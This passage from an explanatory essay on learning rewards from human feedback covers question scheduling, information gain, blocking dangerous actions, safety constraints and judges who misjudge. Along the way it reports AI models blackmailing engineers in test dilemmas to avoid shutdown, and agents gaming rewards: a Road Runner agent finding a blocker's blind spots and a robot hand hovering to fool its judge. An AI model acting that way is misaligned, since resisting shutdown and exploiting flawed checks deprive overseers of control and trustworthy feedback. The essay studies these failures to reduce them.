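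Saving every question for the end would not work either, because the agent needs some idea of the goal from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues compromised by asking often at first and then at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps completed. If the rate at step $t$ is $c/t$, the number of questions between steps $T$ and $2T$ is

$$\int_T^{2T} \frac{c}{t}\,dt = c\log 2$$

whatever the value of $T$. The period from one million to two million steps therefore gets as many questions as the period from two million to four million.

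People do not always keep to such a schedule. One contractor strayed from it, which made progress on the hopping task irregular. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that uneven labelling in some Atari games concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations. A household user would be even less predictable, and might answer twenty questions on Sunday and none for the rest of the week. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, because expecting the user to notice every such moment could demand too much.

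Feedback collected before the policy is trained can still work if the agent stays close to familiar behaviour. Yang and colleagues ask all their questions about stored trajectories, then train a policy on them. They also use a lower discount factor where their estimates of future return disagree, so that the agent relies less on distant rewards that may be wrong. Compared with an earlier method that lacked this adjustment, the score rose from 31.9 to 71.9 on a bin-picking task but fell from 16.8 to 13.8 on a peg-insertion task.

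An agent that learns only from stored behaviour needs less feedback but is less flexible. It is less likely to find a loophole in its reward, and also less likely to discover a much better way to do the task. An agent that explores widely may find both, so its user has to remain available to tell them apart.

### How far a correction carries

An agent needs less feedback when a correction in one situation also improves its behaviour in others. Developers of language-model agents depend on this because they cannot train an agent on every situation it will meet.

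*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a case where earlier training had not carried over. In fictional ethical dilemmas, AI models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, Anthropic traced the problem to its models' initial training, not to a faulty reward in later training. The later feedback came from ordinary chats and did not cover agents that use tools.

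Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training the model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 22 to 15 per cent. When the same responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. The examples of good behaviour alone could evidently have taught lessons that did not carry over well, much as CoinRun's training levels could have taught an agent to run to the right.

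Training on situations quite different from the test was even more efficient. In one dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, whereas in the test the model itself faced the dilemma. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, about 28 times as much data. Training on examples that resembled the test also failed to improve results on separate audits, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to those examples.

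skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, which quotes Anthropic's announcement, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases. Some caution is needed, since a model may recognise a well-known test and behave differently elsewhere. The savings are also in text that a company prepares for training, so they do not translate directly into fewer answers from an individual user.

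Anthropic's later assessment is less encouraging. In the December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from May show that well-chosen training can carry over to very different situations, but developers can't yet assume it will. When it doesn't, someone has to notice and correct the fault again in each new context.

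## How can an agent get more from each question?

When a correction does not carry over to new situations, users have to answer more questions, so each answer should teach the agent as much as possible. In *active learning*, the agent chooses its own questions. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions the user might have and asks the question it estimates would reduce its uncertainty the most. It then uses the answer to update the distribution and chooses the next question.

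### Measuring what an answer is worth

The usual measure is *information gain*. Let $Q$ be a question, $q$ the user's answer and $\theta$ the weights in the user's reward function. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the gain as

$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

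The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's reward function, averaged over the candidate reward functions. This second term is high when the user would be close to guessing. A good question is therefore one the robot can't predict but the user can answer confidently.

Suppose again that the cup robot gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the parent cares mainly about speed or mainly about the child. With the noisily rational model and $\beta = 1$, four comparisons have these values:

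| Comparison | Robot's uncertainty | Parent's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct route or an identical copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The detour or dropping the cup, which is three units worse for either parent | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| The direct route or the detour, one unit apart | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| A faster direct route or a wider detour, three units apart | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

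The first comparison is useless because the parent can only guess, and the second because both kinds of parent would give the same answer. Exaggerating the difference between the two routes makes the answer more than four times as informative.

Robots usually choose one question at a time, because finding the best whole sequence takes too much computation. A theorem by Bıyık and colleagues implies that a robot choosing this way still gets at least 63 per cent of the information that the best sequence of the same length would provide, if it chooses from a finite set of questions and calculates the information gains exactly.

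### Questions that people can answer

A robot that considers only its own uncertainty can ask questions that its user can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that knows only that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. It asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

*Volume removal*, a popular method at the time, picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question showing the same behaviour twice gets the highest possible score, even though the answer would teach the agent nothing. Each copy has a 50 per cent chance of being picked, which the method treats as a perfect split. The researchers think volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually settled on a different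 one first. Information gain gives identical options a score of zero.

Fifteen people tested the methods on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 people tested them on a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

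Letting users answer "about equal" helps too. In simulations, this option reduced wrong answers because users no longer had to guess when the difference was too small to notice.

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Suppose the cup robot can ask only about the direct route and the detour, one unit apart, and the penalty is 0.05 bits per question. The first question gains 0.16 bits. After three answers in favour of the detour, a fourth question would gain only 0.03 bits, so the robot stops. The rule is optimal under the model's assumptions, but a designer still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

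When the judge is allowed to decline a question, the robot can learn to predict when it will. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model as the judge, and it often declined to choose between clips that looked alike. The system multiplies each question's information gain by the predicted chance of getting an answer. It averaged about 88 per cent success on six simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with about 65 per cent for the best earlier method that used such a model. The improvement can't all be credited to better questions, because the system also used a rough reward function written by the model to guide early exploration.

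### Finding what a demonstrator neglected

A robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about whatever it is unsure of. This fails if the robot is confidently wrong, as it may be when the person it learned from wasn't paying attention to everything. The coffee-carrying robot in the May 2026 study by Merker and colleagues has this problem, because its demonstrator concentrated on the cup and passed a laptop at varying distances.

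The robot first calculates how much each feature varies across the $n$ demonstrations:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(\tau_j) - \bar\phi_i\big)^2$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau_j)$ is the value of feature $i$ in demonstration $j$, and $\bar\phi_i$ is its average. A feature that the person was controlling should vary little. Because some features normally vary more than others, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who did and didn't attend to each one. The robot compares the real variances with the simulated ones and picks the most probable set of neglected features. Features that are irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple, would also vary widely, so a language model removes them first.

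Even when demonstrations vary widely, the agent cannot tell whether the person didn't pay attention to the laptop or didn't care about it, because it can infer only the product of attention and importance. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make its estimate of that product more precise.

The robot therefore tries to change what the person pays attention to. It says that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for demonstrations that focus on this. Someone who cares about the laptop should now treat it more consistently, while someone who doesn't has no reason to. When the robot learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else.

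In simulations, the robot started with 10 demonstrations and could request up to five more. When the first 10 had neglected one of the four relevant features, targeted requests worked better than requests about random features, regardless of which feature had been neglected. Targeted requests also helped when two features had been neglected, though the gain depended on which two.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. Each participant gave demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 when participants heard about the uncertain feature. The learned behaviour got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot's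 attempt.

These changes are small, and the improvement depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it gave all demonstrations equal weight for every feature, those given after an explanation also made its behaviour worse, by 0.017. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But that weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was concentrating on, and only the explanation told people what to concentrate on.

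The wording also confused people. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a comfortable working distance, while others kept as far away as possible. Explanations did not significantly reduce the workload, and participants were as likely to prefer watching the robot's attempt as getting an explanation. The researchers had told everyone that staying away from the laptop mattered, so the study did not test whether the robot could recognise someone who was indifferent to it.

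### Using the diagnosis to choose questions

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose preference queries instead.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the standard way to combine the two kinds of feedback. The robot forms its initial beliefs from demonstrations and then refines them with preference queries. If the demonstrations neglected the laptop, those initial beliefs may be wrong, and the robot has to spend its first questions correcting them. Merker and colleagues reset the beliefs before asking anything:

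| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup upright | Well demonstrated | Keep what the demonstrations taught |
| Distance from the laptop | Neglected | Treat all weights as equally plausible |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | Assume a weight near zero |

Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the laptop, so the information-gain formula selects pairs of trajectories that differ in their distance from the laptop, without any special rule.

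The robot can also tell the person to focus on that distance when comparing the trajectories. It then interprets the answer with

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,[\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)]\right)}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the attention paid to feature $i$. Without an explanation, the robot assumes equal attention to every feature. With one, it sets $\beta_i$ to zero for all features except the neglected ones.

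The researchers simulated every case in which the demonstrations neglected one or two features, both in the coffee scene and in a scene where the robot carried a utensil past a stove. Across these 20 cases, resetting the beliefs improved the reward by an average of 13.0 per cent over standard active learning after five questions, and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent after four questions, came in the stove scene when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

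Much of the improvement came from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected features. A version that only corrected beliefs about irrelevant features beat the standard method but did worse than the full reset.

Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated version of the coffee task, with and without the reset and with and without explanations. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks in all four conditions, 80 in total. The demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and a person beside the table in the other. The reset and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and using both helped more than using either alone.

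Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, lowering the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The reset had no effect on workload. Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four conditions. One participant appreciated knowing what the robot was unsure about, but another didn't know how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

That participant had noticed a real weakness. If people consider only the laptop, their answers don't show how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If the laptop's weight grows to 0.9, the other weights can have a combined length of at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or about 0.44. So as the robot becomes more certain about the laptop, it can undervalue everything else. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance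 with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

When the robot kept its original beliefs, explanations eventually made simulated users less helpful, but they made real people in the user study more helpful. This is probably because simulated users considered every feature equally well without an explanation, so they had no attention problem to fix. Real people do have this problem, so the user study is the better guide here, but it stopped at ten questions and helpfulness could still decline after that.

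The user study made the robot's job easier than it would be in a home, because the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis and a program provided the initial demonstrations. In the simulations, where the robot made its own diagnosis, it sometimes classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. It then threw away good information and was worse off until enough answers had replaced it. Classing a neglected feature as well demonstrated may be worse for the user, because the robot would keep a false belief and ask about other features.

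Merker and colleagues also used workload ratings from the May study to compare answering questions with giving demonstrations by guiding a robot by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and different groups of people rated the two methods. Questions clearly save physical effort, but there is no good evidence yet that they take less thought.

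### Making the search practical

Finding the best question can take a lot of computation. The October simulations drew their questions from 30,000 trajectories, which form about 450 million pairs. Robots therefore usually score only a sample of the possible questions. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) calculate what the best question would look like and build it directly.

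They represent the options and the user's ideal as points in a space, and assume that people struggle with comparisons between very different options as well as very similar ones. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances of the two options from the user's ideal, the probability of choosing $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_B^2 - d_A^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^4 + d_B^4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\sigma_0$ is the amount of noise. Suppose the robot's best guess is that a user wants it to stay 30 centimetres from the laptop, but the user's ideal is 35. With the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the user picks the better option 62 per cent of the time when comparing 29 and 31 centimetres, 71 per cent for 20 and 40, and 61 per cent for 0 and 60.

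The method places the two options on opposite sides of its best guess, a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which it is most uncertain. On artificial data, it learned preferences more accurately than random questions or a search through a fixed set. When tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, it had the lowest error in every experiment, though searching a set of candidates sometimes came close. If only existing items are available, the method looks for a pair close to the ideal one. On a collection of text summaries, this approach was about as accurate as a full search and much faster, but the researchers tested it on only one user's preferences.

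The setting also limits what a question can reveal. If the laptop is in a far corner of the room, all routes across the table will be about equally far from it. *CRED* (2026) therefore designs the environment as part of the question.

Information gain is hard to calculate for neural network reward models because it requires a distribution over thousands of parameters or more. A common solution is to train several models and ask the user questions on which their predictions differ. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead track uncertainty in 200 combinations of parameters and update it after each answer. With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated tasks, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as training several models.

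For each of the five methods, Zhou and Biyik tried choosing questions by information gain, by disagreement between models and by uncertainty about the answer. Only information gain consistently matched or beat choosing questions at random. Uncertainty can favour questions like the one about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, where the answer is hard to predict only because the user would be guessing.

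### When random questions do as well

Random questions work well when most pairs of behaviours differ in the way the robot needs to learn about. In their October study, Merker and colleagues show this with a robot arm that carries a knife past a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations did not account for where the knife pointed, ten random questions led to much the same behaviour as ten chosen ones, because the knife's direction varied so much between the available trajectories that almost any pair was informative.

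When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to either the cat or the stove, the robot that asked random questions kept the knife closer to the neglected one. Few of the available trajectories stayed clear of both, so random pairs rarely showed how to balance the two distances. The robot that used standard active learning also kept the knife too close, but the robot that reset its beliefs stayed clear of both.

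*LEMUR* (2026) found that the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more than careful selection. Compared with using random pairs of clips, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large brought a modest gain. A designer with a fixed number of questions might therefore do better to lengthen the clips before refining how questions are selected, provided that users can still judge them.

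Choosing which questions to ask also helps less when the user has already given a lot of detail. In *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026), a shopping assistant asked follow-up questions about whatever it was most unsure of. After a short request, this method raised a score for seeking new information from 0.602 to 0.946. After a detailed request, the score was about 0.98 with or without the method.

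For language models, the benefit of active selection may be too small to justify the computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, training them on comparisons between their own answers, judged by other models. Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. The researchers think a model's own answers are varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well.

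Active selection did make training more stable for the weakest model, Gemma-2B. When the model learned from random pairs to avoid harmful answers, its average score on general tests fell by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed. This advantage was much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which was quite different from information gain. It picked prompts where the model was uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the model's own implied reward. When that difference is large, the model already rates one answer well above the other, so the judge's choice may add little information. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against active learning in general.

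A better rule for choosing questions can still improve a reward model for language. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and chose questions in batches of 50. Its rule combines spreading questions over many kinds of answers with choosing questions where the model is most uncertain. On its own, the first approach worked well early but later stopped improving, while the second started slowly and caught up. The reward model predicted people's choices more accurately with the combined rule than with either approach alone.

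That experiment measured the accuracy of the reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues measured the behaviour of the trained language model. A more accurate reward model does not always lead to better behaviour. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the five methods differed in how well they predicted preferences, but agents trained on their rewards performed about equally well.

An agent may not need to know the whole reward function. If the cup robot will never take either of two bad routes, learning which one the parent dislikes more won't change what it does. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) therefore divides questions between comparisons whose outcome is most uncertain and comparisons among the most promising candidates. The second kind may reveal less about the whole reward function, but the answers are more likely to affect what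 the agent does next.

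## Can feedback prevent an unacceptable outcome before it happens?

However well the cup robot chooses its questions, most corrective feedback responds to something that has already happened. The robot brushes past the child, the parent sees this and objects, and the reward model changes. That is good enough for a missed cup, but not for an injury, because even one injury is unacceptable.

An agent that learns purely by trial and error has no reason to avoid an action until it has tried that action or a similar one. To prevent the first unacceptable outcome, a person or model has to correctly judge states the agent has never visited, where learned models are least reliable. Researchers have tried blocking dangerous actions, asking users about imagined behaviour, and constraining the agent or making it more cautious.

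### Why a large penalty may not be enough

The obvious remedy is a large negative reward. Suppose a harmful act costs 50 but opens up a stream of 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

$$-50 + \frac{1}{1-0.99} = -50 + 100 = 50$$

so the agent still gains by it. The penalty would have to exceed 100, or 1,000 with a discount factor of 0.999, and a designer who doesn't know about the stream can't work this out. A block or a hard constraint removes the option, so its price no longer matters.

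Even a penalty that outweighs every possible gain can fail to stop an agent from doing what it penalizes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested such a penalty in Pong, applying it when the agent moved its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time but never stopped entering it completely. The paper traces this to forgetting, since an agent that avoids the area no longer experiences the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

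### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues instead had a person supervise agents in three Atari games, and chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. The person watched every frame and replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a program, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

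| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

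Road Runner was harder because there were more ways to die, and because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and score more points. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker failed to recognise this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised level. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate to a twentieth but did not eliminate deaths. The agent had in effect searched for the blocker's mistakes, as agents do with a frozen reward model.

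The human labour also grows quickly. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and $N$ is the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the area, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken 110 days of watching. A careful agent is therefore more expensive to supervise in this way than a reckless one, because it seldom does anything the blocker could learn from.

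Blocking has other drawbacks. The researchers wanted the blocker to catch every dangerous action, so they set it to stop actions even when the estimated risk was low, which led to false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a blocker wrongly stops 1 per cent of safe actions, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real danger, and an owner might well switch it off. A block can also rule out good strategies. In Space Invaders, the rule forbade players from shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. This made no difference to the scores, apparently because the agent did not use that strategy anyway.

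The person also has to recognize the danger early enough to prevent it. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. A last-moment block would not help the robot that ran out of power long after passing its charging dock. Users who cannot foresee a danger need help judging it as well as a way to intervene.

Recent systems leave more of this work to learned models. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside a robot's policy to decide when to step in, what to do, and when to hand control back, with a person as a backstop. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a guard that predicts what the camera would show after a robot's proposed movement and judges the movement before the robot makes it. Using the predicted images raised the guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, from 75.6 to 81.0 per cent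 on one set of real-robot data and from 72.1 to 77.4 per cent on another. This is still far from the reliability that Saunders and colleagues needed.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Instead of waiting for a dangerous action, an agent can ask the user about an imaginary one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns a world model and uses it to construct trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of trajectory:

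- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, a rough substitute for information gain;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be reward hacking;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

Each question $\tau$ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures one of these four qualities, $p$ is how likely the trajectory is according to the world model, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. With a low $\lambda$, the system can ask about situations the agent would rarely reach, but the user may not be able to make sense of them.

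In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square that also contained a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the training environment identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST identified all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. But the users were simulated, and the system could query them about any position in the square. The researchers also wrote the world model by hand for this task, so the test did not show that an agent could learn a good enough model by itself. When the final test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes worse.

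Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena so that the system could learn to predict what the agent would see. Contractors then spent two shifts, 10 hours in total, judging clips that the system generated by drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

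The resulting agent collected two apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. All the falls during training were the contractors' mistakes. The ordinary agent collected all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times. It lost 1 point for each fall, and it failed to learn the task when the penalty was raised to 5 or 10.

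The method worked about as well when the researchers removed every trajectory with a fall from the data. The contractors had marked positions near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to avoid the edge without examples of falls. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning signs. For example, a robot can hold a porcelain cup safely above a stone floor until it opens its gripper. They suggest having the robot practise with plastic cups, in the hope that it will also learn not to drop porcelain ones.

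Newer work has made the questions quicker to produce. ReQueST constructs questions through a slow search, which it repeats after each round of answers. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user instead drives a car in the learned simulator for a few minutes, including off the road. The system cuts these drives into clips. The user then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

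The reason a user gives for a preference changes what the reward model learns. In the paper's example, the chosen clip gets a target probability of 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.75 corresponds to a difference in reward of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the safe clip and the unsafe one. In experiments with real users, having the users drive saved a lot of computation. Their safety reasons could make the car significantly safer, but sometimes performance or another aspect of safety got worse.

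A simulator may not even be necessary. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, describe imagined outcomes as a few totals, such as the number of critical patients and the severity of a lockdown, and ask which combination is better. They measured how well the reward learned from the answers ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true reward. When a language model answered the questions from a written description of the goal, the method scored 0.85 on one version of an insulin-dosing task, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. On one version of a traffic task, the method scored about zero and the direct approach scored 0.27. No people answered the questions, so the study does not show whether people could judge combinations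 that may be physically impossible.

All the methods that use a learned simulator depend on its accuracy. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that safety filters trained in a learned simulator miss dangers where the simulator is wrong, which can lead to real accidents. If the simulator shows a wet cup staying in the gripper when a real one would slip, the user will see nothing to object to.

### Constraints and caution

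A constraint keeps safety separate from the task. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected harm, the aim is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the harm allowed. Many methods enforce the limit through an adjustable penalty $\lambda$, which grows as long as the agent causes more harm than $d$. In the earlier example, with a fixed penalty of 50 and a gain of 100, $\lambda$ would have to climb from zero to more than 50. The designer no longer has to guess the right figure, but the agent keeps committing the harmful act until the penalty is high enough. The limit also applies to an average, so a $d$ of one collision per thousand trips allows that many.

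*SafeDojo* (2026) moves this process into a simulator. It trains robot policies on predicted video, so the early collisions happen only in simulation, and it applies an adjustable penalty for unsafe behaviour. It reports higher task success and less collision risk. But each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate over long sequences.

A constraint also covers only harms that someone has defined. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a bad reward. Singha's method makes the agent more cautious by giving less weight to a reward when several estimates of future return disagree or when human ratings vary. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in tests with simulated raters. This relies on the assumption that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty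 is greatest, so the method gives no protection when all the estimates and raters share the same mistake.

### Why reward models need examples of bad behaviour

Current reward models for robots do make mistakes of this kind. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three models that score videos of robots by comparing their rankings with people's. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, the models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs. On tasks that required a tool, they agreed on only 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

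Tian and colleagues blame the training data, because robotics researchers mostly collect and publish successful demonstrations. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, also finds that the large datasets contain few failures. A reward model trained only on successes can fit the data by rewarding anything that looks like progress, and a lid moving toward the table looks like progress whether or not it hits the bowl.

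They then gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference, but adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. Adding a score for every moment of those videos improved it by about 10 per cent on the hardest tasks. Some researchers would rather measure the model's uncertainty than collect failures. Tian and colleagues reply that it is extremely hard to estimate how often a model wrongly accepts bad behaviour if the data contain no examples of it. This objection seems right, and it also applies to Singha's method.

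Nobody should injure a child to obtain an example of failure, but there are safer sources. Tian and colleagues first suggest that researchers stop discarding the failures that already happen during testing and routine use. Researchers can also turn videos of successes into examples of failure by cutting them off before the end or pairing them with a different instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) found that leaving out the shortened videos raised a reward model's error from 0.845 to 1.075. However, altered videos cannot show everything that goes wrong in practice, such as a robot trying to recover from its own mistake.

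Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four ways of collecting examples of failure: guiding a robot arm through mistakes by hand, recording an existing policy's attempts, filming a person making the mistakes, and generating them in a simulator. They used each set to adapt the same reward model, then trained a real robot on three tasks using the model's scores and a person's judgement of whether each attempt succeeded. The robot succeeded in 40 per cent of trials with the original reward model and in 60 to 73 per cent with the adapted ones. Guiding the arm by hand gave the highest average success rate, but with only 60 trials for each source, the differences between sources could easily be due to chance.

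In one task, which required the robot to stack cups, the original model gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some were already stacked. Training with this model reduced the robot's success rate from 45 to 5 per cent.

More examples of failure did not always help. Ten attempts per task by the existing policy improved the reward model, but 20 made it worse than it was without adaptation. Larger sets also meant longer training, so it is unclear which caused the decline.

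All of these failures were harmless tabletop accidents. A simulator could safely show worse ones, but someone has to think of them first. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' program could spoil a successful run in seven ways, such as letting go too early or stopping halfway, and none involved a person getting in the way.

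## What if the user judges wrongly or cannot judge?

Collecting examples of failure helps only if someone can recognise a failure. A parent who watches the cup robot through a camera above the sofa may not see how close it passes to a child on the other side, and so may approve the trip. Some mistakes of this kind remain no matter how many answers the user gives.

### Errors that more answers do not remove

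In a 2017 experiment, people judged the movements of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grab a ball. Rogero recounts that the hand learned to hover in front of the ball instead, which fooled the human observer.

A mistake like this differs from a slip of attention. Suppose each user estimates how much better one behaviour is than another. Their estimates contain a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ and a constant error $b$, which comes from the camera angle and is the same for everyone. If the agent averages $n$ estimates, its expected squared error is

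$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the error falls from 1.25 for one answer to 0.26 for a hundred, but never below 0.25.

Meanwhile the agent becomes more certain. Suppose hovering looks one unit better than a clumsy but real grasp, so users choose it 73 per cent of the time. An agent that starts at even odds between "hovering is one unit better" and "hovering is one unit worse" will, after a hundred answers in that proportion, put the odds at about $10^{20}$ to 1 in favour of hovering. More answers from the same view would only reinforce the error, so a second camera would help more.

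### Judging from an incomplete view

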